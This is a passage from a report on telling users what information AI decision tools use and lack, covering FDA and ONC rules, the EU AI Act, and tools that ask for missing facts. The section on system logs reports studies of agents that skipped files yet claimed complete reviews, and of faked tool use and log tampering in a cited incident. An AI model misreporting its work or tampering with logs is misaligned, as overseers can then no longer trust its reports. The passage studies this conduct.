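The argument is weaker where people are not really free to disagree, as some Allegheny workers felt when managers reviewed their overrides. Patients might also prefer that their doctors not see the disclosed information if it made the doctors' decisions worse, a possibility that a later section examines. And if the law requires only that information be available, a developer can comply by publishing a document that nobody can find or understand.

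### Guidelines for designers

Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards set out an early version of the principle in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001). They argued that a "context-aware" system, which uses sensors to infer what people are doing and responds automatically, must show its users what information it has, how it got that information and what it is about to do. For example, an office phone system that silences calls during meetings could show that it had detected three people in the room and inferred a meeting. If the three were only eating lunch, they could see the mistake and correct it.

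This principle covers the information a system has about the current situation, but it doesn't require a list of what is missing. Bellotti and Edwards addressed missing information by arguing that systems should defer to people instead of simply acting for them, because technology cannot sense or infer some human aspects of a situation.

Microsoft's Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction, 18 guidelines its researchers published in 2019, focus less on inputs. Microsoft advises designers to help users understand how often a system may make mistakes and to give them access to an explanation of its behaviour. Users can have both and still not know what information the model lacks. Another guideline recommends displaying information relevant to the user's current task, but this concerns what the user sees rather than what the model used. A designer could follow all three at the hotline without telling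 workers whether the score reflected the call.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) proposed a standard short document for developers to publish with a model. This "model card" covers the model's intended uses, its performance for different groups of people, the data behind it and any caveats. The basic details include the model's input features, so readers can learn what information the model has. The format has no section for relevant information the model lacks, although developers could put this under the caveats. A card also describes the model in general, so a doctor cannot learn from it that one patient's record is incomplete.

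The design studio Projects by IF includes a pattern called "epistemic disclosure" in its catalogue of interface designs. In the studio's example, a panel in a fictional council's advice service states that the council funded the AI model, the company SaxCorp trained it, and it was last updated in July 2024. Designers who follow the pattern must disclose the model's background, including how its makers collected the training data, but not what the model lacks. Users have to infer that. For example, a resident asking about a parking rule from September 2024 could guess from the update date that the model might not include it.

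Projects by IF warns that these details could overwhelm people and that the pattern is very hard to achieve with a single large language model. It recommends building a system from smaller components. That would make it easier to show which body of information an answer came from, but it would also restrict how developers build the product.

### The FDA's test of independent review

US law reflects the argument about independent review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. Excluded software avoids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversight that applies to devices, which can include a review before sale.

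Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, it must work with medical information, and it must support recommendations to a health professional. Fourth, it must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

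The January 29, 2026 version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains how developers can meet Criterion 4. The guidance is not binding, and developers may use another approach that satisfies the Act. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the required inputs and explain in plain language how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality the data must have. These disclosures resemble the feature transparency that Balakrishnan and colleagues tested.

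The FDA also recommends that the output for each patient include relevant "knowns/unknowns", such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. A fixed list of inputs cannot do this. The guidance gives examples of software that would and would not qualify:

| Software's purpose | What the doctor can learn about the basis | Regulated as a device? |
|---|---|---|
| List treatments for end-stage kidney disease | The inputs, how the patient matches the treatment guidelines, and whether any expected information was missing from the record | No |
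| Suggest follow-up for chronic lung disease from a patient's age and daily steps | The inputs, how the software collects them, and problems such as days without step data | No |
| Suggest follow-up after a mammogram | Too little about which information the software takes from the record or the radiologist's report | Yes |
| Rank treatments for depression | The inputs, but not the full studies or which of them best match the patient | Yes |

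The kidney software takes the patient's diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details from the medical record and compares them with published guidelines. If a laboratory result is missing, the doctor sees this alongside the list of treatments and can order the test or look for the result elsewhere. In the lung example, a patient may seem to have become less active because the device recorded nothing for ten days. A doctor who can see the missing days has a reason to question the average before calling the patient in.

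The developer of the mammogram software trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but the FDA still concludes that a doctor could not review its recommendations independently. The FDA gives three reasons: the inputs are undisclosed, the datasets are described in too little detail, and there is no information about which variables mattered most. Naming the inputs is not always enough. In the depression example, doctors know which facts about the patient the software used, but they cannot check the research behind the ranking.

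Warnings about missing values would not catch every fault. To detect the false zeros in Allegheny County, the software would have had to compare the values with another source, such as the original records.

The guidance is less clear about information the software never uses. The FDA expects recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". Read strictly, this would exclude almost any tool, because doctors often know something important that isn't in the record, such as a patient having said that they cannot travel to a clinic three times a week for dialysis. But the FDA also describes doctors combining a recommendation with other information they have, which suggests that it doesn't expect the software to have everything. A developer could treat the patient's ability to travel as an "unknown" and display a prompt about it. However, the FDA's examples of unknowns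 concern problems with the software's own data, so a developer could probably follow the guidance without such a prompt.

Criterion 4 also does not apply to everyone who might need the information. Software that advises patients or their carers counts as a device however well it discloses its inputs, although the FDA does not enforce its device requirements for some low-risk products. Software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, fails Criterion 4 because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review its basis. The FDA also expects time pressure to increase automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. These limits fit the purpose of the test, because disclosure can replace some government oversight only if the user has the training and time to use it.

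The FDA recommends avoiding information overload by putting the most relevant details first and making others available on request. A designer can therefore emphasise a missing laboratory result and leave the full list of inputs on another page. The FDA also says developers may need to test their displays with users.

### The federal rule on source attributes

A second American rule covered far more software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified systems to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. HHS (2023), ONC's parent department, reported that more than 96 percent of hospitals used certified technology.

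ONC finalized its HTI-1 rule in January 2024, aiming to give clinical users a consistent set of basic information about the algorithms they used. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users from January 2025. These included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data behind it, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain it.

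According to a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy, the attributes also included uses that the developer cautioned against and the tool's input features. For input features, developers had to state only whether the tool used certain personal characteristics, such as race, sex and age. A developer could meet this minimum without telling a doctor whether a readmission score used yesterday's blood test.

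The warnings about unsuitable uses could reveal some gaps. If a developer cautioned against using a tool for pregnant women, a doctor might suspect that the model lacked data about pregnancy. But HTI-1 did not require developers to state which relevant facts each model lacked, and the source attributes described the tool, not its data on a particular patient. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* quotes ONC as saying it had also not finalised a proposed requirement for software to indicate clearly when other companies' source attributes were unavailable.

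In December 2025, less than two years after the source attributes took effect, ONC proposed removing them. The change is one of the revisions in HTI-5, a proposed deregulatory rule that would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. ONC called the source attributes the "model card" requirements. According to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, ONC received more than 6,400 public comments. The American Hospital Association asked the agency to keep the decision support requirements as they were.

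ONC published the final rule on October 28, 2026. The agency dropped many of its proposals and removed only 14 criteria, but it kept the change to decision support. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the rule ends the duties to provide source attributes and to manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026. Developers may still publish the information, and hospitals may require it in their contracts.

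Nonalgorithmic argues that many decision support tools also fall outside the FDA's device rules, which leaves a federal rule against discrimination as their only minimum standard. But a developer that relies on the Cures Act exclusion still has to meet Criterion 4, and the FDA recommends identifying the inputs as part of doing so. Because the FDA does not review non-device software before sale, the developer makes the first judgment about whether its disclosure is good enough.

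The discrimination rule, as HHS issued it in 2024, requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use inputs measuring race, sex, age and certain other characteristics. HTI-1 had required developers to supply much of this information, but hospitals will now have to obtain it themselves.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems in many fields, including many hiring tools and medical devices. Article 13 requires the company that provides such a system to make it transparent enough for organisations to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The company must supply instructions that describe the system's intended purpose, accuracy and limitations. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include specifications for the input data or other relevant information about the data used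 for training and testing.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it is not working properly, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output and decide not to follow it. The Act therefore has the same aim as Criterion 4, but it applies to systems that regulators supervise, whereas Criterion 4 helps determine which software the FDA does not regulate.

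Neither article explicitly requires a notice about information the system lacks, though a provider could reasonably treat missing information as one of the system's limitations. The instructions for hiring software, for example, might explain that the score does not reflect the interview. A warning that one applicant's work history had failed to load would help the recruiter notice a malfunction, as Article 14 requires. But the wording lets providers decide how specific to be, and "where appropriate" leaves some doubt about when they must describe the inputs at all.

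The instructions required by Article 13 go to the organisation using the system, which may not pass them on to its staff. A recruiter, for example, might never see a manual that the personnel department has filed. Article 14 partly addresses this by requiring providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand it. The Act separately requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

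These duties do not apply yet. A National Law Review article of July 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. So nobody can yet judge from experience whether Articles 13 and 14 lead to disclosures that people use.

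### Whether anyone reads the documents

ONC's main reason for removing the source attributes was developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with them. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility in its original proposal. If doctors never open a document, it cannot help them review a recommendation, and developers waste the time they spend writing it.

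The developers' reports deserve some weight because developers can see how often users open a page in their software. But complying with the requirement was a burden on them, so they had an interest in the answer. Even accurate figures would be hard to interpret, because a document that describes a model in general may need only one reading. A doctor who sees 2,000 risk scores in a year and reads the tool's description once would have opened it for 0.05 percent of the scores, yet might have learned everything useful in it.

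Most workers at the Allegheny hotline had not learned the model's inputs from the county's published documentation, which supports part of ONC's case. But they wanted to know the inputs, and the clinicians interviewed about their information needs wanted such information in the software. This is evidence for putting the information where people work, although people do not always read information they have asked for.

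Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read the source attributes at the bedside, but argues that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy software, oversee it and check its safety. Some public comments made the same point. These teams can act on information that would be useless to a doctor during a shift. For example, they might discover that a risk score depends on a blood test that their hospital runs only on weekdays. They could then change the testing schedule, warn staff about weekend scores or buy a different tool.

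Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the comments opposed the removal. The comments show that hospitals and others valued the requirement. Neither the comments nor ONC's evidence about clinicians shows how often hospital teams used the source attributes or whether they chose better tools as a result. A study could partly answer these questions by asking hospitals for the minutes of their purchasing decisions and counting how often a source attribute led them to reject a tool or change how they used it.

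Nonalgorithmic shows what checking can reveal with the example of a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, but the figure rose to 84 percent after people reviewed the cases, so reviewers reversed more than half of the AI's refusals to approve. The public learned of this because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain them. The example is a good argument for monitoring results but a weaker one for documenting inputs, since the figures do not show whether the AI lacked information that the reviewers had or misjudged the same information.

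### Trade secrets and cost

The FDA recommends describing the basis of a recommendation whether or not the software is proprietary. Companies may also object that disclosure would give away their work to competitors, but for most tools, naming the inputs reveals little of commercial value. A competitor who learned that the kidney software used laboratory results and a diagnosis would still know little about how to build a rival product.

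The objection is stronger when the choice of input is the invention. The first company to find that daily step counts help in managing lung disease might want to keep this secret. But a doctor who didn't know the tool used step counts wouldn't know to check whether the patient had left the device in a drawer. The inputs a company most wants to hide may therefore be the ones doctors are least likely to guess. A regulator could protect the formula and still require the company to name the inputs.

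The cost of documentation is harder to judge. HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but this covers all the changes to certification, not just the removal of the source attributes. Naming a model's inputs should be cheap, because the developers chose them. Testing a tool at outside hospitals, writing up the results and updating the documents with every new version probably cost much more. A regulator worried about the burden could drop some of the 31 attributes and still require developers to disclose the inputs.

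Removing a disclosure requirement can also shift work to hospitals and clinicians. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that they objected that they would now have to vet AI tools without standard disclosures. A developer with 300 hospital customers could write one document for all of them. Without a common requirement, each hospital may have to negotiate for the information separately, and a small rural hospital has less bargaining power than a large chain.

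ONC answered the wider complaint about shifting costs by arguing that customers probably already pay for the removed functions. It expects customers to see what each function costs more clearly if developers charge for them separately. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) adds that the agency assumes developers will invest their savings instead of lowering prices. A hospital could therefore pay the same price for its software and pay extra for information that used to be included. Whether this happens will depend on how many developers continue to publish their documentation. ONC has not ruled out returning to AI oversight in a later rule.

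Before ONC made its final decision, The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) proposed keeping the disclosures but requiring developers to make them machine-readable, as part of continuous monitoring. This could make the disclosures useful even if doctors never opened them. If a developer supplied a complete list of expected inputs in a standard format, the hospital's software could compare it with each patient's record and show the doctor only the missing inputs.

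## Tools that ask for missing information or report what they have read

Software that shows a doctor which inputs are missing from a patient's record could also ask for them. If the doctor supplies a missing input, the model can recalculate, so the doctor doesn't have to judge how much to adjust a prediction that left it out.

### Asking the user for a few extra facts

*Towards Integrating Personal Knowledge into Test-Time Predictions* (Lage, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) argues for this approach with the invented case of a transgender man who takes testosterone. A model in an emergency department flags him as at risk of a heart problem, largely because his haemoglobin is high for a patient recorded as female. Testosterone can raise haemoglobin, but he doesn't know this, and his doctor doesn't know about the treatment. A notice that the model lacks his full medical history would probably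 not help him. The software could instead respond to the unusual haemoglobin by asking whether he takes testosterone, and correct its estimate when he answers.

This approach requires less of users than a prompt about unobservables does, because they need to know facts about their own lives but not how those facts affect the prediction.

Nobody will answer a hundred questions, so the software has to choose a few. Lage and colleagues start with past cases in which the extra facts are on record, and fit a model that includes them. For a new person, the model averages over the possible answers to every question it has not asked. It then picks the question that should leave the prediction least uncertain:

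expected uncertainty = sum over the possible answers of P(answer) × uncertainty of the prediction given that answer

These tools measure uncertainty as entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome is 1 bit when the chance is 50 percent and 0 when the outcome is certain. In an invented example, a model gives a patient a 50 percent chance of relapse. Half of similar patients would answer yes to question A. A yes would raise the estimate to 90 percent and a no would lower it to 10 percent, so the expected uncertainty after asking is 0.47 bits. Only one in ten would answer yes to question B. A yes would raise the estimate to 95 percent and a no would lower it to 45 percent, which leaves an expected 0.92 bits, so the software asks question A.

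Question B resembles Meehl's broken leg, since a yes is rare but nearly decisive. A tool that chooses questions this way will seldom ask about such facts, though it may do so when the information the model already has makes a yes more likely. For example, few patients take testosterone, but the proportion is higher among those with a female gender marker and unusually high haemoglobin, so the question may be worth asking them.

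Lage and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. In one, a model predicted a recipe's cuisine from its single-word ingredients and could ask about 87 others, such as those with two-word names. In the other, it identified birds and could ask about their colours. Ten questions closed at least half of the performance gap between a model with no extra facts and one with all of them. Choosing questions for each recipe scored 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.26 for asking the same ten about every recipe. For birds, the two methods did about equally well for the first six questions, and choosing questions for each bird did better after that. A designer could therefore begin with a few standard questions and then tailor the rest.

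The researchers had hidden part of each dataset, so no person answered any of these questions. Real users may misunderstand a question, forget or lie. In *User Studies in Human-Feature-Integration*, Li, Lefebvre and colleagues looked at how people respond to being asked. In their first study, people suggested facts that a salary-predicting AI should consider about them. Of the 41 participants whose answers the researchers kept, 25 preferred an AI that used their suggestions and 3 did not. Most of the rest were neutral. Participants' belief in the AI's accuracy did not fall significantly after the exercise.

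In the second study, 58 people answered 22 yes-or-no questions about their health and habits, and found even this fairly demanding. They were confident in their own choice of the five most useful questions, but most said they would prefer a computer to choose. Li and colleagues leave open whether people's answers improve the predictions. The method also needs past cases that include the extra facts, so it cannot ask for facts that nobody has collected.

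### Asking only what could change the decision

A tool also needs a rule for unanswered questions. Misra, Kaulgud and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Build vs. Buy Decisions in Enterprise Software*, describe a prototype that advises companies whether to build software or buy it. Each factor, such as the company's in-house expertise, is a question with a few set answers, each of which may favour building or buying. Users can skip any question. The tool then treats that factor as neutral instead of guessing its value, and shows the user where information is missing. Misra and colleagues illustrate the tool with a single case, a payments system for a central monetary authority, so nobody yet knows whether it improves decisions.

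A neutral value is better than a hidden guess, but it can still mislead. If a user answers four of twenty questions and three of the answers favour buying, the tool may lean towards buying even though the other sixteen answers could reverse the result. Displaying the sixteen unanswered questions doesn't show the user which ones to answer.

In *Unknown is not normal*, the emergency physician Vera Zúñiga (2026) proposes a way to identify which missing information matters. His system computes standard medical scores from a doctor's notes. A language model reads the notes and marks each input as present, absent or unknown, with an exact quotation as evidence. Ordinary code then works out the lowest and highest scores still possible. If both fall in the same risk category, the system reports that category. Otherwise, it asks only about inputs that could change the category.

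The HEART score for chest pain, for example, counts 0 to 3 points as low risk and 4 to 6 as moderate. A blood test called troponin contributes 0 to 2 points. If the other inputs add up to 2 points and the troponin result is missing, the final score could be 2 to 4, which is either low or moderate risk, so the system asks for the result. If the other inputs add up to 0, the score stays in the low-risk range whatever the result, so the system doesn't ask.

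Vera Zúñiga compared this rule with three alternatives on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, using six medical scores. One alternative asked for every missing input, and another treated missing findings as normal. In the last, a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, decided for itself what to ask and when to answer. A simulated clinician answered the questions, either perfectly or with some errors and some answers of "don't know":

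| | Ask for everything | Ask only what could matter | Language model decides | Treat missing as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category, perfect clinician | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Questions per case, perfect clinician | 1.78 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Patients placed in too low a category, perfect clinician | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Correct category, imperfect clinician | 87.0% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 88.0% |
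| Patients placed in too low a category, imperfect clinician | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 8.4% |

Asking only questions whose answers could matter halved the number of questions without reducing accuracy. The method that treats missing findings as normal seems to do slightly better with an imperfect clinician, but only because Vera Zúñiga counted a refusal to give a category as an error. It rarely asked questions, so the clinician was rarely unable to answer one. It still placed about one patient in twelve in too low a category.

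Vera Zúñiga's rule is related to the measure of information value that Guo and colleagues illustrated with umbrellas, since in both a fact matters only if it could change the choice. Their measure requires probabilities, but the rule requires only the range of possible values. A tool that uses the rule will therefore ask about very unlikely possibilities, which the entropy method would tend to skip. The extra questions are reasonable in an emergency department, where missing a heart attack is much worse than asking an unnecessary question.

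Complete information may be less common in practice than in benchmarks. Of 584 published case reports that Vera Zúñiga examined, only 52 percent contained enough information to determine the risk category, and for the HEART score the figure was 13 percent. His accuracy figures are probably too high for ordinary hospital notes, because he tested the rule on notes written by a language model, which were tidier than real ones. The rule also depends on a fixed formula with known inputs, so it would detect a missing troponin result but not missing information about whether the patient can get to the hospital for a follow-up visit.

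### Why language-model tools need a fresh account each time

A language-model assistant can use different information for each question. Besides its training data, it may use documents found by a search, records from a connected system, notes from earlier conversations (often called memory) and the user's messages.

Users need to know what the model received for each answer, which can be much less than what it had permission to open. Suppose a county connected an assistant to a family's case file. If a hotline worker asked whether the father had been violent, the software might search the file and pass two police reports to the model. If the worker then asked who looks after the toddler, it might pass on a school letter instead. A notice that the assistant "can use the case file" would be true both times, but it would not show that the first search had missed a third police report.

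The most common design is a source panel, which lists the passages behind an answer. *SpheriCity* (Qayyum, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a chatbot that answers questions about 36 reports, totaling about 2,800 pages, on how cities manage materials and waste. In one version, the software finds 40 passages that resemble the question, ranks them again with a more precise method, and passes the best 12 to the language model. The user can open each source in the panel and read the original text.

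The software labels each passage with its file name and page number when it splits up the reports, and the panel takes its page numbers from these labels. The model therefore has less opportunity to invent a source, but it can still misrepresent a passage. In the version that merges two draft answers, the model's instructions also require it to cite files and pages in its text, so it might cite a real page for a claim that the page doesn't support.

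Six sustainability experts rated answers the researchers had generated in advance. They trusted answers with specific citations more, and said they needed to be able to check the evidence quickly. They also caught mistakes of geographic scope. One answer used Panama City, in Central America, to answer a question about Southeast Asia, and others treated Florida as a city. The experts noticed these errors because they knew the subject. A newcomer could have missed them even after opening every citation and finding the quoted text in place.

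A source panel also leaves out whatever the search failed to find. Each of SpheriCity's 12 passages has at most 2,500 characters, so an answer about barriers common to Southeast Asian cities could cite three cities correctly and ignore a fourth. A list of records read and not read would address this. For the family's case file, the list could be "2 of 17 documents used. Not used: police report of 3 May, 14 others." The software can produce this list without the model, because it has the contents of the folder and a record of what it passed to the model. Long lists would need sorting, perhaps by putting first the documents that are recent or of the same type as those used.

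The assistant should show a date for each source, because a single date can't show how current each one is. The model's training data might end in January, the county's records might have last been updated on Friday, and the newest document used in an answer might be two years old. A worker asking about last night would most need to know when the records were last updated. A worker asking about a change in state law would need to know whether the answer came from a current document or from training data.

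### Notices of omitted data

An assistant can also drop part of the data it is analysing. *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 people with no training in data visualization as they made charts of films or cars with ChatGPT. The researchers then gave the opening requests from all 60 sessions to Gemini and Claude.

Claude often omitted data points without telling the user. Some omissions were defensible. For example, it left out cars listed with zero horsepower, and those zeros, like the false ones in Allegheny County, were probably missing values. But a user who doesn't know about an omission can't judge whether it was sensible. Other charts omitted so many points that the data looked incomplete. ChatGPT caused similar trouble by making calculations it didn't disclose. Two participants made almost identical charts of film budgets and takings over time, but the trends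 ran in opposite directions because one chart used the yearly average and the other the yearly total.

Lee and colleagues recommend disclosing such choices beside the part of the chart they affect. For example, a note under the chart could state that it leaves out 14 of the 406 cars because their horsepower was not recorded (these figures are invented). They also suggest marking whether a claim follows from the displayed values or draws on outside knowledge. ChatGPT, for instance, explained changes in fuel efficiency by the oil crisis, which may be right but cannot be checked against the chart because the oil crisis was not in the dataset.

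Participants tried to check the data or the calculations only three times in 60 sessions. A notice on the screen would inform users without relying on them to ask. Listing every choice would overwhelm them, however, so Lee and colleagues advise showing only those that materially affect the result and letting users open the rest. They did not test any of these notices.

### Whether models notice that facts are missing

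An assistant could also ask for missing information before answering. This works only if the model detects when important information is missing, and 2026 tests of models on medical problems suggest that they often don't.

*ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can tell when incomplete information is still enough to settle a clinical score. The researchers tested each model only on scoring systems it had already explained correctly, so its mistakes should not be due to ignorance of the rules. Accuracy still fell when information was missing. In 102 of the 125 errors the researchers classified (81.6 percent), the model assumed a plausible value for a missing item and reached a definite conclusion. In another 18, it treated the gap as a reason not to decide, or chose a more severe result as a precaution. Instructions to be more careful seemed to change how often models declined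 to answer, without making them better at recognizing when they should.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 open-ended medical conversations and gave the rest to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A good response would acknowledge the gap, express suitable uncertainty or ask a question. Two independent clinicians judged a sample of 50 responses without knowing which model had written them. One found 52 percent appropriate and the other 70 percent. The four language models approved between 66 and 84 percent of the same responses. A developer who relies on language models to grade this behaviour may therefore think a tool is safer than clinicians would.

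The rates are hard to interpret because the deletions were crude. Of the 33 different messages in the sample, 14 were still answerable after the cut, and 24 broke off mid-word, which signals missing text in a way that a real gap in a patient's history would not. In the 28 responses where Afrasyab judged that important clinical information really was missing, the clinicians approved 46 and 68 percent. This suggests the answerable messages were not the main reason for the poor results.

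*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches. The models did not become more cautious as patients gave less information, and stayed confident even when they were wrong. A headache patient who hasn't mentioned a stiff neck may not have been asked about it.

A model can detect that a necessary condition is missing and still fail to hold back its answer, so *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) scores detection and abstention separately. For example, a response might mention that there is no troponin result but still call the patient low-risk.

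*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gave versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT 200 sets of clinical evidence and three options: make a diagnosis, ask for one more item, or hand the case to a clinician. Many earlier tests would have counted the last two as the same refusal to answer, even though a model should ask when a blood result is missing and hand over the case when no available test will settle it. When Qwen asked for an item, it received the answer from the original case record. The new information affected its readiness to decide more clearly than the accuracy of its diagnoses. A tool that asks good-sounding questions could therefore become more decisive without becoming much more accurate.

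The agent in Vera Zúñiga's comparison did much better than these results suggest. It answered too early in only 0.2 percent of cases with a perfect clinician and 2.7 percent with an imperfect one. It was a newer model than those Afrasyab tested, and it had a list of the inputs each score needed and a calculator to check them. The list probably helped a lot, since the model only had to compare it with the notes. When designers can specify the necessary facts in advance, as for a standard score, they can reasonably let an assistant ask for them. When the question is open-ended, the absence of a request is weaker evidence that nothing is missing.

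### Why the account should come from the system's logs

A designer could easily produce a scope notice by asking the model to list what it read. That list may be wrong, but the software usually keeps a log to check it against.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models as agents that worked through tasks by themselves, using tools to open and search files. The five tasks included vetting a collection of mathematical proofs and checking a billing service for security problems. In each, the agent had to review a set of files and report how it had scoped the review. The files were small enough for every model to take in at once. The researchers compared the final report with the log of the agent's actions, counting a file as opened if the model had received even one line found only in that file.

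Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of runs. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, and checked how many each report missed:

| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Agent skipped files and disclosed it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Agent skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Agent skipped files and reported a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

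Only about a fifth of the 774 incomplete reviews came with a disclosure, but a notice generated from the log could have warned the user in all of them. The warning would have been useful because agents reported 83.2 percent of defects when all the relevant lines had reached the model and 1.8 percent when they had not.

The share of incomplete reviews with a false or missing disclosure ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents opened more files when they were required to delegate parts of the work to other agents, but they still failed to disclose what was unread in 83 to 100 percent of the reviews that remained incomplete. Logs therefore need to include the work of every agent involved.

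These rates come from only five tasks, which Smyth and colleagues designed to be demanding, so a worker who asks an assistant about three short documents will probably see the problem less often. The 152 honest disclosures show that models can report gaps accurately, so better training might make their accounts more reliable, though past efforts are not very encouraging. OpenAI reported that it reduced false claims in an earlier model by rewarding it for admitting failure, but its later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading accounts of 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews.

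Smaller checks can use the same principle. Vera Zúñiga's code rejected any finding whose supporting quotation did not appear word for word in the notes, and treated the input as unknown. In the chart study, Claude reported analysing 719 films from a dataset of 709. Counting the rows in code would have given the right number.

A log of which files an agent opened does not show how much of them it read, since an agent can open a file and read only its first page. Among runs in which agents opened every file, 17.8 percent covered less than half of the lines, so a notice should give the share of each document that reached the model. Even a log with this detail does not show whether the text influenced the model's answer. A model with access to the log can also tamper with it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a July 2026 incident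 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool use. The software that keeps the log should therefore run outside the agent's control.

A log also covers only the files the tool could open. If last night's police report was never added to the family's folder, a notice that the assistant had read all 17 documents would be accurate, but the worker might conclude that nothing was missing.

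## Whether disclosure improves decisions or only lowers trust in the model

A notice that accurately describes a model's inputs may not improve decisions. Users might respond as intended and depart from the model only when they know something it lacks, or they might take the notice as a general warning that the model is poor. They would then rely on it less in every case, including the many where the missing information makes no difference. Holstein and colleagues warn that messages about a model's limitations can "overshoot" in this way and cause algorithm aversion, which means relying on a model less than its accuracy warrants.

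The best evidence that disclosure helps is the demand-prediction experiment, in which naming the model's inputs reduced error by 25 percent. The main reason for doubt is the house-price experiment, in which prompts about missing features brought no significant improvement.

### Why the two main experiments disagree

The experiments differed in many ways at once:

| | Demand prediction | House prices |
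|---|---|---|
| What the message named | The feature the model used | The features the model lacked |
| Features on the screen | Two | Eight |
| Features missing from the model | One, unrelated to the model's input | Three, partly overlapping with the inputs |
| Feedback | After every product | After each of the 12 training houses, then none |
| Comprehension check on the message | Yes | None reported |
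| People who saw no message | Varied their reliance on the model too little | Had largely learned to use the missing features |

The two messages gave people nearly the same information, because participants in both tasks could see all the features and infer which ones the message left out. Whether the message named the model's inputs or its gaps therefore probably explains little of the difference in results.

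Holstein and colleagues suggest that the prompts may have added little because participants had already received feedback during training. Feedback alone cannot explain the result, because participants in the demand task saw the actual demand after every product and the disclosure still helped them. Either the housing participants learned more from feedback, or something else made the prompts less useful.

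Feedback may have taught these participants more because houses are familiar. Holstein and colleagues chose the task for this reason, and recruited partly through Facebook groups for first-time buyers and property investors. They also expected some participants to know online price estimates such as Zillow's. Someone who knows that a second bathroom adds value needs only a few surprising prices to suspect that the model has ignored it. When people predict demand for an invented product, they have to learn both what the extra feature is worth and whether the model uses it.

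The measured effect may also depend on when accuracy is measured. Holstein and colleagues compared accuracy on the 12 houses that followed training. If a message mainly helps people learn faster, its benefit would be greatest during training and could have disappeared by then. In that case, an experiment that counts people's early predictions would find a larger effect.

Participants in the housing task may also have had less to gain from varying how much weight they gave the model. Holstein and colleagues balanced whether the missing features raised or lowered the price, but not by how much. If the features mattered about equally for most houses, people who gave the model the same weight every time would have lost little.

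The comprehension check is a weaker explanation. The repeated prompts changed how participants made their predictions, so many people must have read them.

The two results may also differ less than they appear to. The standard error of the $2,760 benefit from repeated prompts implies a 95 percent range from roughly $700 worse to $6,200 better. If people without prompts were wrong by $20,000 on average (an invented figure), the top of this range would be a 31 percent improvement, so the experiment would not rule out a benefit as large as the one in the demand task. The true range is probably wider, because each person made 12 predictions and the regression accounted for differences between houses but not between people. The same problem weakens the experiment's one sign of harm, which was that less experienced people who saw only the initial prompt made larger errors.

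Familiarity with houses seems the most likely reason for the different results, because it would explain why the group without prompts did so well. But the two experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered.

### Trust, average reliance and telling cases apart

Studies of disclosure often conflate trust, average reliance, and the ability to tell when to rely on the model. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Average reliance is how far people move toward the model's predictions across all cases. Telling when to rely on the model means following it when it is likely to be right and departing from it when the missing information matters. Disclosing what information a model has and lacks is supposed to improve this ability, which neither trust nor average reliance measures.

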